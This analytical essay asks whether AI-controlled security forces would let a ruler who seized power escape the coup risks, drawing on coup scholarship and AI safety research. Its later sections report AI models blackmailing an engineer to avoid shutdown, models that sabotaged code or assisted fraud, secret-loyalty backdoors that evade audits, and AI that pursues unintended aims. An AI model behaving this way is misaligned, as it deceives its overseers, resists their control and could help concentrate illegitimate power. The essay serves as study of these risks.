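In Iraq, the first split came after thirteen days. On July 17, 1968, members of the Ba'ath Party and a group of army officers overthrew President Abdul Rahman Arif. The Ba'athists, led by Brigadier Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, needed the help of three officers close to the president: Abd ar-Rahman al-Dawud, who commanded the Republican Guard; Abd ar-Razzaq an-Naif, a senior officer in military intelligence; and Saadoun Ghaidan, who commanded the tanks at the palace. Al-Bakr became president and an-Naif prime minister. On July 30 the Ba'athists forced out an-Naif and al-Dawud, who was away in Jordan. Like the generals in Benin, al-Dawud could not count on a subordinate. Ghaidan had sided with the Ba'athists, so al-Dawud's command of the Guard did not protect him.

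Al-Bakr then removed his military partners within the party. General Hardan al-Tikriti had led the capture of the old prime minister and become defence minister. In 1970 Saddam Hussein, another member of the ruling council, persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning a coup. Al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti, who was assassinated in Kuwait the next year. In 1971 al-Bakr also forced out General Salih Ammash, another leader of the original coup and interior minister until 1970, and sent him abroad as an ambassador.

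This matches the pattern that Goldring and Matthews found, but the purges did not make al-Bakr safe. In 1973 his own security chief, Nadhim Kazzar, tried to overthrow the government, and the defence minister died in the attempt. Al-Bakr had removed the generals, but Hussein, whose power came from the party and its security services, forced him to resign in 1979. Goldring and Matthews do not count Hussein as a key plotter in 1968, because he commanded no significant forces and played only a small supporting role. A ruler who replaced only the army with machines could still be removed by a rival like Hussein.

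The five colonels who led Mali's coup of August 18, 2020 stayed together. They included Assimi Goïta, who commanded special forces, and Malick Diaw, the deputy commander at Kati, the base near the capital where the mutiny began. Under pressure from neighbouring states, they installed Bah N'Daw, a retired officer, as interim president in September and made Goïta vice-president. On May 24, 2021, N'Daw announced a new cabinet that left out two of the five, defence minister Sadio Camara and security minister Modibo Koné. Soldiers arrested N'Daw and his prime minister within hours, and Goïta soon took the presidency.

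The dispute was over shares of power, as the theory predicts, but it was not between two armed factions. N'Daw held the highest office but commanded no troops of his own. The colonels could still remove him, so he kept his authority only as long as he did not interfere with their posts.

Burkina Faso comes closest to a rogue coup. Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba, who commanded one of the country's three military regions, overthrew President Roch Kaboré on January 24, 2022. Captain Ibrahim Traoré supported that coup, and Damiba later put him in charge of an artillery regiment in the northern town of Kaya. On September 30 Traoré used a small part of the army to overthrow Damiba, who formally commanded all of it. For two days it was unclear whether units loyal to Damiba would fight, but then he resigned and left for Togo.

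Captain Traoré said that Damiba had failed to stop the jihadist insurgency, the same charge Damiba had made against Kaboré. Four days before the September coup, insurgents had attacked a supply convoy and killed soldiers. So Traoré's motive may have been the war more than any quarrel over offices, though factions explain why he was able to act on it.

### When the forces are machines

Political scientists call the supporters whom a ruler needs to stay in power the winning coalition. The ruler keeps them loyal with money, posts and other favours. Years before the recent work on AI-enabled coups, Heather Roff argued on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that autonomous weapons, which track and attack targets by themselves, could make these rewards unnecessary. Such weapons need no pay and cannot object to a policy. If the ruler linked them to surveillance of people's movements and online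 activity, the weapons could frighten members of the coalition into obedience.

Roff considers the objection that rulers still need bureaucracies, whose members still want something in return. She answers that past experience may be a poor guide, because no ruler has yet had a means of violence that did not depend on other people's support. A reader's comment on the post describes a less distant possibility, in which riot-control robots still need remote operators. The ruler would still need a coalition, but could shrink it by gathering the operators in a few places, recording what they did and having a small number of armed loyalists watch them.

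If a head of state takes power with the help of the engineers who train the AI, the executive whose company supplies it and the official who directs its use, these people are a seizure group too. They have shown that they will help overthrow a government, and they share control of the force that did it. Engineers might simply replace generals in the winning coalition. How much this matters depends on how many people share control.

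With one person in control, there is no partner who could turn the machines on the ruler. The remaining danger, which premise 4 covers, is that someone else alters the systems or takes them over.

If three people each command a third of the machines, any two can overpower the other. Requiring all three to approve every order might prevent this, but Pinochet's junta also had a unanimity rule. Three people with machines could still keep a bargain better than three generals in one respect, because a general cannot guarantee that every captain will obey, and reliably obedient machines would replace the captains. That would remove the obstacle Geddes and her co-authors describe, and the three would have to trust only each other.

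A group of thirty has more possible traitors than a group of three. If each partner independently had a 1% chance of attempting a coup in a given year, a ruler with two partners would face about a 2% risk of an attempt, and a ruler with 29 partners about 25%. The real difference is probably smaller, because each member of a larger group controls less, needs more accomplices who might talk, and may wait for somebody else to take the risk. Even so, thirty people with separate access to the machines are more like the army of Benin than like a single ruler.

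A ruler who seizes power with partners also has to get rid of them. According to Goldring and Matthews, rulers hesitate to purge officers because they need help against uprisings and foreign enemies. Machines that provided this help would make a purge less risky for the ruler. Partners who foresaw this might demand their own share of control before joining the coup, or strike first after it. Machines that promised one person complete security could therefore make it harder to recruit the others.

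### Safe dates and the prize for a second seizure

Many partners who could attempt a coup never do. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) explains this with a model fitted to data on cabinet ministers in 15 sub-Saharan African countries between 1960 and 2004. In most of these countries, a minister's risk of dismissal by the same leader rose with time in office, typically by about half between the first and fifth years. In some countries it later fell.

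In the model, ministers gradually build up connections inside the government until they have enough to stage a coup. The ruler dismisses any minister who has reached that point and would gain from a coup. A minister would rather stay loyal if

γV_L ≤ V_M,

where γ is the chance that a coup succeeds, V_L is the value of becoming ruler and V_M is the value of remaining a minister. A failed plotter loses everything. Because a new regime is fragile, V_L is lower than it would otherwise be. A seat in an established government, by contrast, is fairly secure.

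Some ministers reach a "safe date", after which they would not attempt a coup even if they could. Before that date, a minister capable of a coup is a threat even if attempting one is not yet worthwhile. This is because the ruler would dismiss the minister just before a coup became worthwhile, and the minister, expecting this, would act sooner.

Leaders in these countries had about a 17% risk of losing office, by any route, in their first year, and roughly half that by the tenth. The evidence for safe dates is less direct, since nobody observed the ministers' intentions. Dismissals could also fall in later years because rulers had already removed the ministers they distrusted, though this cannot explain why dismissals rose earlier. The model also assumes that rulers know exactly which ministers could stage a coup, and so always dismiss them in time, but Damiba plainly did not know this about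 Traoré.

If AI makes new regimes secure, a second seizure becomes more rewarding, because whoever carries it out also gets a secure regime. This inference is based on the model by Francois and his co-authors, but they do not draw it themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister's post is worth 1 a year and the ruler's is worth 4, and that a regime that survives its early period lasts ten years on average. Staying loyal to an established ruler is then worth 10. If a new regime has only a 50% chance of surviving its early period, becoming ruler is worth about 20. A coup with a 40% chance of success is therefore worth 8, so the minister stays loyal. Now suppose that AI removes the early fragility. Becoming ruler is then worth 40 and the same coup is worth 16, which is more than the 10 from staying loyal, so the minister has a reason to attempt it.

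AI might also make the coup less likely to succeed. In this example the minister stays loyal if the chance of success falls below 25%. But if AI can do the minister's work, the ruler may no longer need him, and a post he could lose at any time is worth less than 10. For someone with no access to the AI systems, the chance of success may be close to zero, in which case the size of the prize hardly matters. An engineer or official who shares control of them could have a much better chance, and would gain a regime that others would find very hard to overthrow.

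## Uncertain loyalty among officers and soldiers

When Damiba put Captain Traoré in charge of an artillery regiment, he did not know that Traoré would overthrow him. Once the coup began, the other officers in Burkina Faso had to pick a side before they knew which side everyone else would pick.

A ruler who does not know which officers are loyal may promote a future traitor or dismiss a loyal one. But officers' uncertainty about each other usually protects the ruler. As Sudduth points out, officers hide their opinions because a dictator can punish them for speaking, so most of an army could want the ruler gone without any officer knowing how many others agree.

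### Why officers join the side they expect to win

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), on which Davidson draws, argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Earlier scholars had mostly compared coups to battles, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or to elections, in which officers support the side they agree with.

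Singh illustrates this with a standard game in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather agree than clash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two commanders control the capital. One prefers the government and the other prefers the plotters. If they take the same side, it wins without a fight, which is worth 3 to the commander who prefers that side and 2 to the other. If they take opposite sides, their soldiers kill each other and both get 0. Let p be the chance that the second commander joins the coup. The first commander, who prefers the government, does better by joining it too if

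2p > 3(1 − p),

which holds whenever p is above 60%. By the same reasoning, the commander who prefers the plotters should defend the government if the other is less than 40% likely to join the coup. Either side can therefore win with both commanders' support, depending on what each expects of the other.

This is why plotters try to make success look settled, as in Davidson's example of the radio station. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh advises plotters to announce that they have already won and to shut down any stations they do not use. Holding parliament buildings and airports also visibly signals who is in charge. A broadcast is especially useful because each officer who hears it knows that the others are hearing it too.

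Singh's evidence comes from 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed, and the results of a country's past coups help predict the result of the next. Singh argues that generals have the authority and contacts to convince others that the outcome is settled, while earlier successes make a new one believable. But Sutton (2016) objects in a review of *Seizing Power* that the statistical case relies on only these two patterns. Generals may win simply because they command more troops, so the finding about rank fits the battle theory as well as Singh's.

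In interviews, officers who had been on either side of coups in Ghana told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They said they wanted to be on the winning side and did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. Former plotters may prefer to remember themselves as prudent, but these answers help explain why most coups involve so little fighting.

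### The Soviet coup of August 1991

Singh's one detailed case outside Ghana, the failed coup against Gorbachev, is a hard test for his theory. The Soviet Union's top military leaders supported the coup, so both the balance of force and Singh's finding about rank suggested that it would succeed.

On the morning of August 19, Soviet television showed *Swan Lake*, interrupted by bulletins announcing that Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee had taken power (The Moscow Times, 2016). The committee had begun as Singh would advise, but it did not control all the news. It let nine newspapers keep publishing, and two new radio stations kept broadcasting from sites including the White House, the Moscow parliament building where Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, led the resistance.

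The committee then held a press conference that made it look weak. While asking a question, a journalist mentioned that Yeltsin had called the takeover unconstitutional and that someone had called for a general strike. Television viewers could see acting president Gennady Yanayev's hands shaking.

Yeltsin's supporters also spread the claim that soldiers were deserting the committee in large numbers. This was misinformation, according to Singh's account as summarised in Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). The committee had far more force than Yeltsin, but its members became almost certain that their troops would not obey.

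The committee planned a night assault on the White House by the army, the KGB (the state security service) and the Interior Ministry's troops. It postponed the attack from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m., but no attack came. According to an account from San José State University, the army was waiting for the KGB to start, the KGB for the army, and the Interior Ministry's troops for both. The coup ended on August 21, when the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later*.

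The coordination theory explains the waiting well, since no service wanted to attack alone, but it explains Alpha's refusal less clearly. The commandos may have expected the committee to lose, but they may also have been unwilling to kill civilians no matter who would win.

### Broadcasts that failed and loyalties that held

Control of a broadcasting station does not always decide a coup. On June 4, 1979, rebels in Ghana freed Jerry Rawlings from detention and took him to Broadcasting House, where he called on the junior ranks to mutiny. Later that day the head of the army, General Neville Odartey-Wellington, shot his way into the building and announced that the coup had failed. Africa Confidential reports that he then switched to asking Rawlings to come and talk, so any officer listening could infer that the coup had not failed. Rawlings's side killed the general in the fighting that followed,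 and the chief of defence staff went on air to address troops still loyal to the old junta, according to Graphic Online.

In Turkey in July 2016, plotters seized the state broadcaster and had a newsreader read an anonymous statement. Singh considers this a mistake, because a general who shows his face risks his life and so appears to expect success. The plotters also failed to shut down CNN Türk before President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke on it. Orbach concludes instead that in a modern country with many channels, no single broadcast can make a coup look finished. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) explain that Turkey's competitive elections gave those parties a reason to prefer Erdoğan's government to an uncertain future under the military.

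Singh's theory could not be disproved if every failed coup counted as a failure of messaging. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raises a related problem in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In 1967, plotters in Ghana tried to overthrow the National Liberation Council, a junta that had taken power the year before. Singh argues that they came close to success because they controlled information. Yet the coup ended when middle-ranking officers loyal to the junta arrested them, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging in this counter-coup attempt.

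Orbach also argues that ideology can decide a coup. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers occupied much of central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put down the rebellion and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did not act. Because the army regarded him as divine, even sympathisers abandoned the rebels.

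This case is partly compatible with Singh's theory. The emperor's order could settle the matter because every officer expected the others to obey it. Singh similarly credits King Juan Carlos's television broadcast, made in military uniform, with defeating the 1981 coup in Spain. But officers had these expectations because they shared a belief in the monarch's authority, so belief and expectation can both be part of the explanation. Most rulers who have just seized power lack comparable authority and must rely more on looking like the winner.

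Singh's theory probably works best in armies like Ghana's, which supplied seven of his eight detailed cases. Anderson (2016) cautions in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* that countries where bloodless coups are normal need a different analysis from those where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy. Officers who have lived through several coups can recognize when one is succeeding, while those who have never seen one may fall back on the law or their existing orders.

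### Why a successful coup may protect its leader

Sudduth argues that rulers installed by a coup are safe early on because a successful coup is evidence of armed support. This explanation also depends on what officers believe about each other. Supporters may later feel that the ruler has not rewarded them, or may blame the ruler for a lost battle. After a year or two, officers can no longer assume that the people who backed the coup would do so again, so its success stops protecting the ruler.

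Singh's theory suggests that this protection is weaker than it looks. If many soldiers joined a coup only because they expected it to win, its success is better evidence that the plotters managed expectations well than that many people would fight for them later. The ruler may still be safe for a while, because everyone has just seen everyone else obey. But a captain who bluffed an army into submission has shown much less support than a general whose whole army chose to follow. Nobody has separated these two kinds of coup in the survival data, so Sudduth's results support her explanation but don't show that it is right.

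Her formal model shows why a ruler might use this quiet period for a purge. In the first period, the ruler decides how hard to purge, and the officers then either attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability p₁, or wait. If they wait, their chance of success in the second period is

p₂ / (1 + c),

where p₂ is what their chance would have been without a purge and c is the severity of the purge. Officers tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off, which means that c can be at most p₂/p₁ − 1.

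Suppose officers have a 10% chance of overthrowing the ruler now and would have a 40% chance later. The ruler can then carry out a purge that cuts the later chance to as low as 10%, and the officers will accept it because an immediate coup would do no better. If their chance is already 40% now, they will not tolerate any purge. If they expect their chance to fall even without a purge, they will attempt a coup immediately.

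A purge works slowly in this model because dismissed officers keep their friends in the army for a time. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Officers refused to obey the replacement and within 17 hours had arrested both the replacement and Sharif. In 1971, Uganda's president, Milton Obote, tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, but Amin still had the support of most of the army and overthrew him.

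Sudduth contrasts these cases with Sudan, where Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a coup in 1969 and then dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major Hashem el Atta, attempted a coup in 1971, but loyal troops defeated it. The example fits Sudduth's argument less well than it appears to, because two years after Nimeiry's coup, the early information about his support should already have been out of date.

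### What a seizure by machines would reveal

A ruler could carry out the kind of takeover that Forethought describes without recruiting any human supporters. Such a takeover would show that the ruler controls the machines, but not how many soldiers and officers support the ruler. If Sudduth's explanation is right, the remaining human forces might not be deterred from a counter-coup as they would be after an ordinary coup. This is an inference, since no such seizure has taken place.

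Suppose officers think a plotter is equally likely to have wide support in the army or hardly any, and that an ordinary coup would succeed 80% of the time with wide support and 20% of the time with hardly any. When they see such a coup succeed, they should raise their estimate that the plotter has wide support from 50% to 80%. A takeover by machines would succeed 95% of the time in either case, so its success is not evidence about support, and their estimate should stay at 50%.

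One could argue that a ruler whose machines can defeat the whole army no longer needs officers' support. Officers join the side they expect to win, so visible superiority would deter a counter-coup by itself. It might also last longer than a reputation for support, because armed drones, unlike officers, do not become resentful when others are promoted.

This reply also rests on reasoning rather than evidence, but it is strong if the machines really are superior and officers can see it. It is weaker if the machines are few or have never fought a real army, because officers would then have to guess how well they work and might disagree. A counter-coup also does not have to defeat every machine. A bodyguard standing next to the ruler could succeed before any machine reacted, and a technician might be able to switch them off.

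Machines would also make officers less reluctant to fight. The officers Singh studied often gave way because they did not want soldiers from the same army to kill each other. They would have no such reason to spare a machine, and a machine that followed its orders would fire on them. A counter-coup would then be more like a battle and less like a coordination game. That would favour the stronger side, which may well be the ruler's, but it would remove one reason defeated factions have usually surrendered quietly.

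AI could also make announcements less believable. Officers tend to believe a general who appears on television because appearing is dangerous for the general, but a forger can fake a video of the general at little risk. Plotters could fake a defection this way, or the ruler a pledge of loyalty. After a few such fakes, officers might ignore real broadcasts too and wait to see which units moved. This would make it harder to start a coup by bluffing, but also harder for a ruler to stop one by appearing on television, as Erdoğan did.

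### Forces that can attack a ruler or stand aside

A ruler who has survived the takeover still needs protection from uprisings and rebellions. An army strong enough to provide it is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The traditional view is that rulers weaken their armies to prevent coups and accept the risk of a strong army only when they face a serious threat from outside the regime.

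McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute part of this logic. Officers who seize power during a war or rebellion must then face the enemy themselves, which makes ruling less attractive. A strong outside threat can therefore make officers more loyal.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds the possibility that the army defects during a popular uprising or rebellion. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, since the new government needs soldiers too. Its officers can therefore let the ruler fall and keep their careers. In Paine's model, this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, even those unlikely to attempt a coup.

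A competent army is less useful to a ruler than it seems, because the army best able to stop an uprising may have little reason to do so. Paine finds that a competent army will reliably defend the ruler only against a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime. Officers who expect the rebels to abolish the army or shoot its commanders cannot sit out the uprising and serve the next government.

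The dilemma is also less severe for some rulers who won power in a long rebellion. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that such leaders had to delegate to their commanders to win battles, and that this shared history makes later promises to share power believable. A ruler who seized power quickly with machines would have no such history with the officers who remained.

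If machines reliably obeyed, the ruler could avoid most of the dilemma. A combat robot has no career to protect under the next government, so it has no reason to stand aside during an uprising. The ruler could also keep the human army small and weak without being defenceless. AI might be even more useful against defection than against coups, because defection requires only inaction and is hard to prevent with threats.

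A partly automated force would still have some of this loyalty problem. Suppose machines guard the capital, but human crews operate the air defences and human technicians repair the machines. Any later government would want the technicians' skills, so they are in much the same position as Paine's competent officers. They could let the ruler fall just by working slowly during a crisis.

### AI surveillance of the officers who remain

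A ruler who still depends on some people could use AI to watch them. Human security services have never been able to read every message or follow every officer. An AI system could compare phone records, travel, bank transfers and computer logins, transcribe conversations, and detect when two commanders with no reason to meet start meeting. It could also replace the human watchers, who can themselves threaten the ruler, as al-Bakr's security chief did in Iraq.

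Surveillance would be most effective while plotters were recruiting. Suppose the ruler has a 5% chance of learning of each attempt to recruit an officer. After ten attempts, the ruler has a 40% chance of having heard of the plot. If AI raises the risk to 20% per attempt, the chance after ten is 89%, and officers who know this may never start a plot.

Plotters who still attempt a coup would have reason to recruit fewer people and rely more on bluff. Singh's theory implies that this can work, because most of the officers who decide a coup's outcome are not part of the plot. They choose a side on the day, after they hear who seems to be winning, so even a perfect record of their conversations the week before would contain no plan to join. A ruler could learn more from AI surveillance about who is disloyal now, but much less about what loyal or indifferent officers would do once a coup had begun.

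A recent account by Human Rights Myanmar describes how the junta that took power in the February 2021 coup has built AI into a large system for crushing opposition. The account covers surveillance of citizens and opponents, and it does not show how well such a system would find plotters among the junta's own officers.

Officers could be easier to watch than other citizens because there are fewer of them, and they live on bases and use military networks that the ruler controls. But they also know how to keep secrets, which could make them harder to watch. Their ordinary work involves moving troops, storing ammunition and meeting other commanders in private, so preparations for a coup can look much like preparations for an exercise.

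A ruler who used AI to monitor officers would have more information than any earlier dictator but might still not know what they thought, because fear would make the data worse. Officers who know that a system analyses their words will praise the ruler in every message, so loyal and disloyal officers will soon sound alike. A system trained on past purges might also learn to repeat the ruler's mistakes, and each new arrest would seem to confirm its judgments.

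Because plotters are rare, even an accurate system for detecting them would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of an army's 5,000 officers are plotting, and the system catches 90% of plotters while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It flags 9 plotters and about 100 innocent officers, so about one in twelve suspects is guilty. A ruler who arrests all of them removes most of the plotters but also gives the innocent officers' friends a reason to think that loyalty will not protect them.

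People who expect to be arrested have little to lose by acting first. Just before the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, the government was preparing arrest warrants for soldiers it accused of supporting the Gülenist religious movement. The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed* argues that these soldiers rushed to act because they would otherwise have been detained the next morning. The government may have been right about many of them, but innocent officers who learned they were about to be arrested would have much the same incentive.

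A ruler could reduce this danger by keeping the list secret and watching the suspects for longer before arresting anyone. That would clear some innocent officers, but it would leave the real plotters in command of their units in the meantime.

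## Whether AI security forces can be trusted to stay loyal

A ruler who replaced suspect officers with machines would no longer have to guess what the officers were thinking, but would have to know how the machines would behave in a crisis. Premise 4 is that the AI obeys the ruler and nobody else. The first half concerns whether the AI is disposed to carry out a genuine order from the ruler. Stolen command codes are a separate problem, because even a perfectly obedient machine would obey a thief who used them.

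### Why machines might be more loyal than soldiers

Most motives behind past coups and defections depend on things a machine lacks, such as an ethnic group, relatives in the crowd it faces or a career to protect.

Developers can also shape and examine an AI model in ways that are impossible with a colonel. They can train it on thousands of examples, put it through thousands of staged crises, and copy the version that did best. They can reset it and repeat a loyalty test with one detail changed, whereas a colonel remembers the last test and may guess the purpose of the next one.

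Some recent results support this optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods greatly reduced the bad behaviour, and the gains held up on a test kept out of the training, in longer staged conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours, devised less effective methods. If engineers could measure disloyalty as well as they measure sycophancy, they could perhaps train it away too. But the agents worked against public benchmarks, and no such benchmark exists for loyalty during a coup.

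AI security forces would not need humanlike loyalty either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. By this standard, a robot bodyguard need not care about the ruler, as long as it obeys whenever the ruler's survival depends on its obedience.

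In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, considers most current language models fairly well aligned, meaning roughly that they have the values their developers intended. But he is very worried about future models. An automated army would need those future models.

### Whether trained obedience carries over to a crisis

Developers can test a machine only in situations they have thought of, and a real coup will differ from any rehearsal. When trained behaviour carries over to new situations, researchers call it generalisation. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who considers generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. Pachocki worries that smarter machines will work in settings less and less like the ones they trained in.

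*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an AI's behaviour depends on the kind of training it receives. Older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

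Training on examples in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice matched the best results with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

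A ruler's engineers would be tempted to make the same mistake. They could drill the machines on staged mutinies until every machine passed, but the perfect score would be weak evidence of how the machines would act in a real mutiny. The training that carried over best to new situations taught principles and the reasons for them. Those principles came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should act and why, rather than from a duty to obey one person. Personal obedience might carry over better, because the rule is simple, or worse, because it is hard to give good reasons for it.

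Kutasov and colleagues also found that where safety training had gaps, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned earlier from general text, including science fiction about AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A robot given an order unlike anything in its training might fall back on similar material, and much science fiction about AI is about machines that turn on their masters.

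If a ruler buys a model and then trains it to obey, the effect of that training could depend on what the supplier taught the model first. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that received identical final training but developed different values because they had earlier learned about different sets of rules.

The methods had not solved the problem by the end of 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' success, since some training generalises far better than other training. But a ruler would need to know which kind the machines had received before relying on them.

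### Machines that secretly serve someone else

A machine secretly loyal to someone else would obey the ruler until that person needed it. To rule this out, the ruler would have to verify that the machine would not change sides for anyone, under any circumstances.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with such a loyalty. In narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to commit extreme acts that would benefit one politician, and otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations where it was supposed to appear, and in at most 1% of those involving a different politician.

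Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models, without looking inside them. Five techniques failed both when the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty and when the auditor also knew which circumstances triggered it. An automated auditor could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones either. When the auditor knew which politician to ask about, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the three main models.

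This last result is better for a ruler than it looks, because a ruler usually has only a few suspects to ask about, such as the other members of the junta, the security chief, the head of the company that supplied the machines and a hostile neighbour. If each answer about the right suspect has a 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 independent answers have a 96% chance of doing so. But in three other versions of the test models, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than about 3% of answers, and in one of the three, none exposed it.

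A more thorough auditor could test every suspect in every circumstance that might matter. With 20 suspects, 50 circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would need 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive if the list is even moderately broad. But a government could probably afford 20,000 automated conversations, and the harder task is to think of the right circumstance. Audits can also raise false alarms. When the questions named both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest ordinary model, which had no secret loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of the automated audits.

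Audits for other hidden behaviours have done better, but not well enough to settle the question. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. One was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

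With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. On the hardest models to audit, the average success rate across all the tools was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Tools for analyzing a model's internal activity helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best questioning methods. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they did not have, so a ruler who trusted it might scrap a loyal army.

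Human experts have also had some success. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In these exercises, there was always something to find. A ruler's auditors would not know whether there was anything to find, so a clean result could mean that the machines were loyal or that the audit had missed something.

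Checking the training data looks more promising. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of the text used to train their models. Between a third and about 70% of the samples it rated most worrying came from the harmful text, depending on how much of that text was in the training data. Even one such sample could prompt an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that better-disguised data might escape the check.

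Finding and removing the bad data may not be enough to repair the model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted habits in Google's Gemini models and found that removing suspicious examples often left the habits in place. This was partly because a model trained on another model's output can inherit that model's habits, even when the individual examples look harmless. A ruler who discovered a problem might have to start again with a different model, which takes time.

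The ruler would also need someone trustworthy to run the audit. Forethought points out that if one company is far ahead of the others, it may be the only one able to check its own product. The ruler would then depend on the word of the person to whom the AI is most likely to be secretly loyal. The AI could also have acquired that loyalty long before any military was involved, because the AI systems that helped build it could have passed it on.

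### Machines that refuse

The AI may also refuse an order because its developers trained it to obey the law or to reject illegitimate seizures of power. According to *PowerBench* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who seek more power, Anthropic's policies already prohibit helping with the illegitimate concentration of power, and OpenAI's prohibit helping to erode civic participation. Forethought wants such rules to cover coups explicitly and to apply to AI that governments buy. At the time of its 2025 report, militaries designed their AI systems only to follow instructions and left human operators to judge whether an order was legal.

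It should be easier to check whether AI forces would refuse an order than whether they have a secret loyalty, because a machine that refuses does so openly. The ruler can give an illegal order in an exercise and see what happens. Before a seizure of power, however, this test is dangerous, because a president who asks engineers whether the robots would surround parliament reveals that he or she is considering it.

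An AI system might help someone report wrongdoing. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2026) lists case studies in which models from several developers coached whistleblowers. In others, the models sabotaged code or assisted fraud, so the cases don't show consistent respect for the law.

Researchers have begun to measure how AI models respond to would-be autocrats. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests models with 96 requests in eight categories, including military coups, surveillance and the suppression of opponents. All the models receive the requests in English, and Chinese-developed models also receive them in Chinese. PowerBench measures how much models help a user and whether this depends on the user's nationality, the language or the people affected.

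Two studies give good reason to test for such differences. Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), whose work PowerBench cites, found that eight models favoured democratic values and leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on material from real influence campaigns linked to authoritarian states, and most helped at least some of the time.

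These tests concern written answers, and a model that drafts propaganda might still refuse to control a gun. Inconsistent refusal is also bad for both citizens and rulers. A robot army that carried out 80% of illegal orders would terrify citizens, but a ruler could not rely on it, because the refusals might come when the ruler most needed obedience.

After a successful seizure, the new ruler may suspend the constitution, replace the judges and issue decrees, so a machine that obeys the law needs some way to decide what the law is. If it obeys whoever holds the office, it will also obey the next person to take the office by force, which gives the ruler little protection once a counter-coup looks likely to succeed. If it still follows the old constitution, it might stand aside when the ousted president returns, or help the president back into power. Only a machine loyal to the ruler personally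 would meet premise 4.

A ruler who controlled the machines could try to train them to stop refusing orders. As before, the test would be whether the machines obeyed in situations the engineers had not rehearsed, and the results of Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a good score in rehearsals would not be enough. The ruler would also have to keep the machines out of service during the training or replace them in stages, using human soldiers in the meantime.

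### Machines with aims of their own

Finally, an AI might pick up aims in training that nobody intended, and obey only as long as obedience serves those aims. This is the only exception Forethought makes to its forecast of a stable regime.

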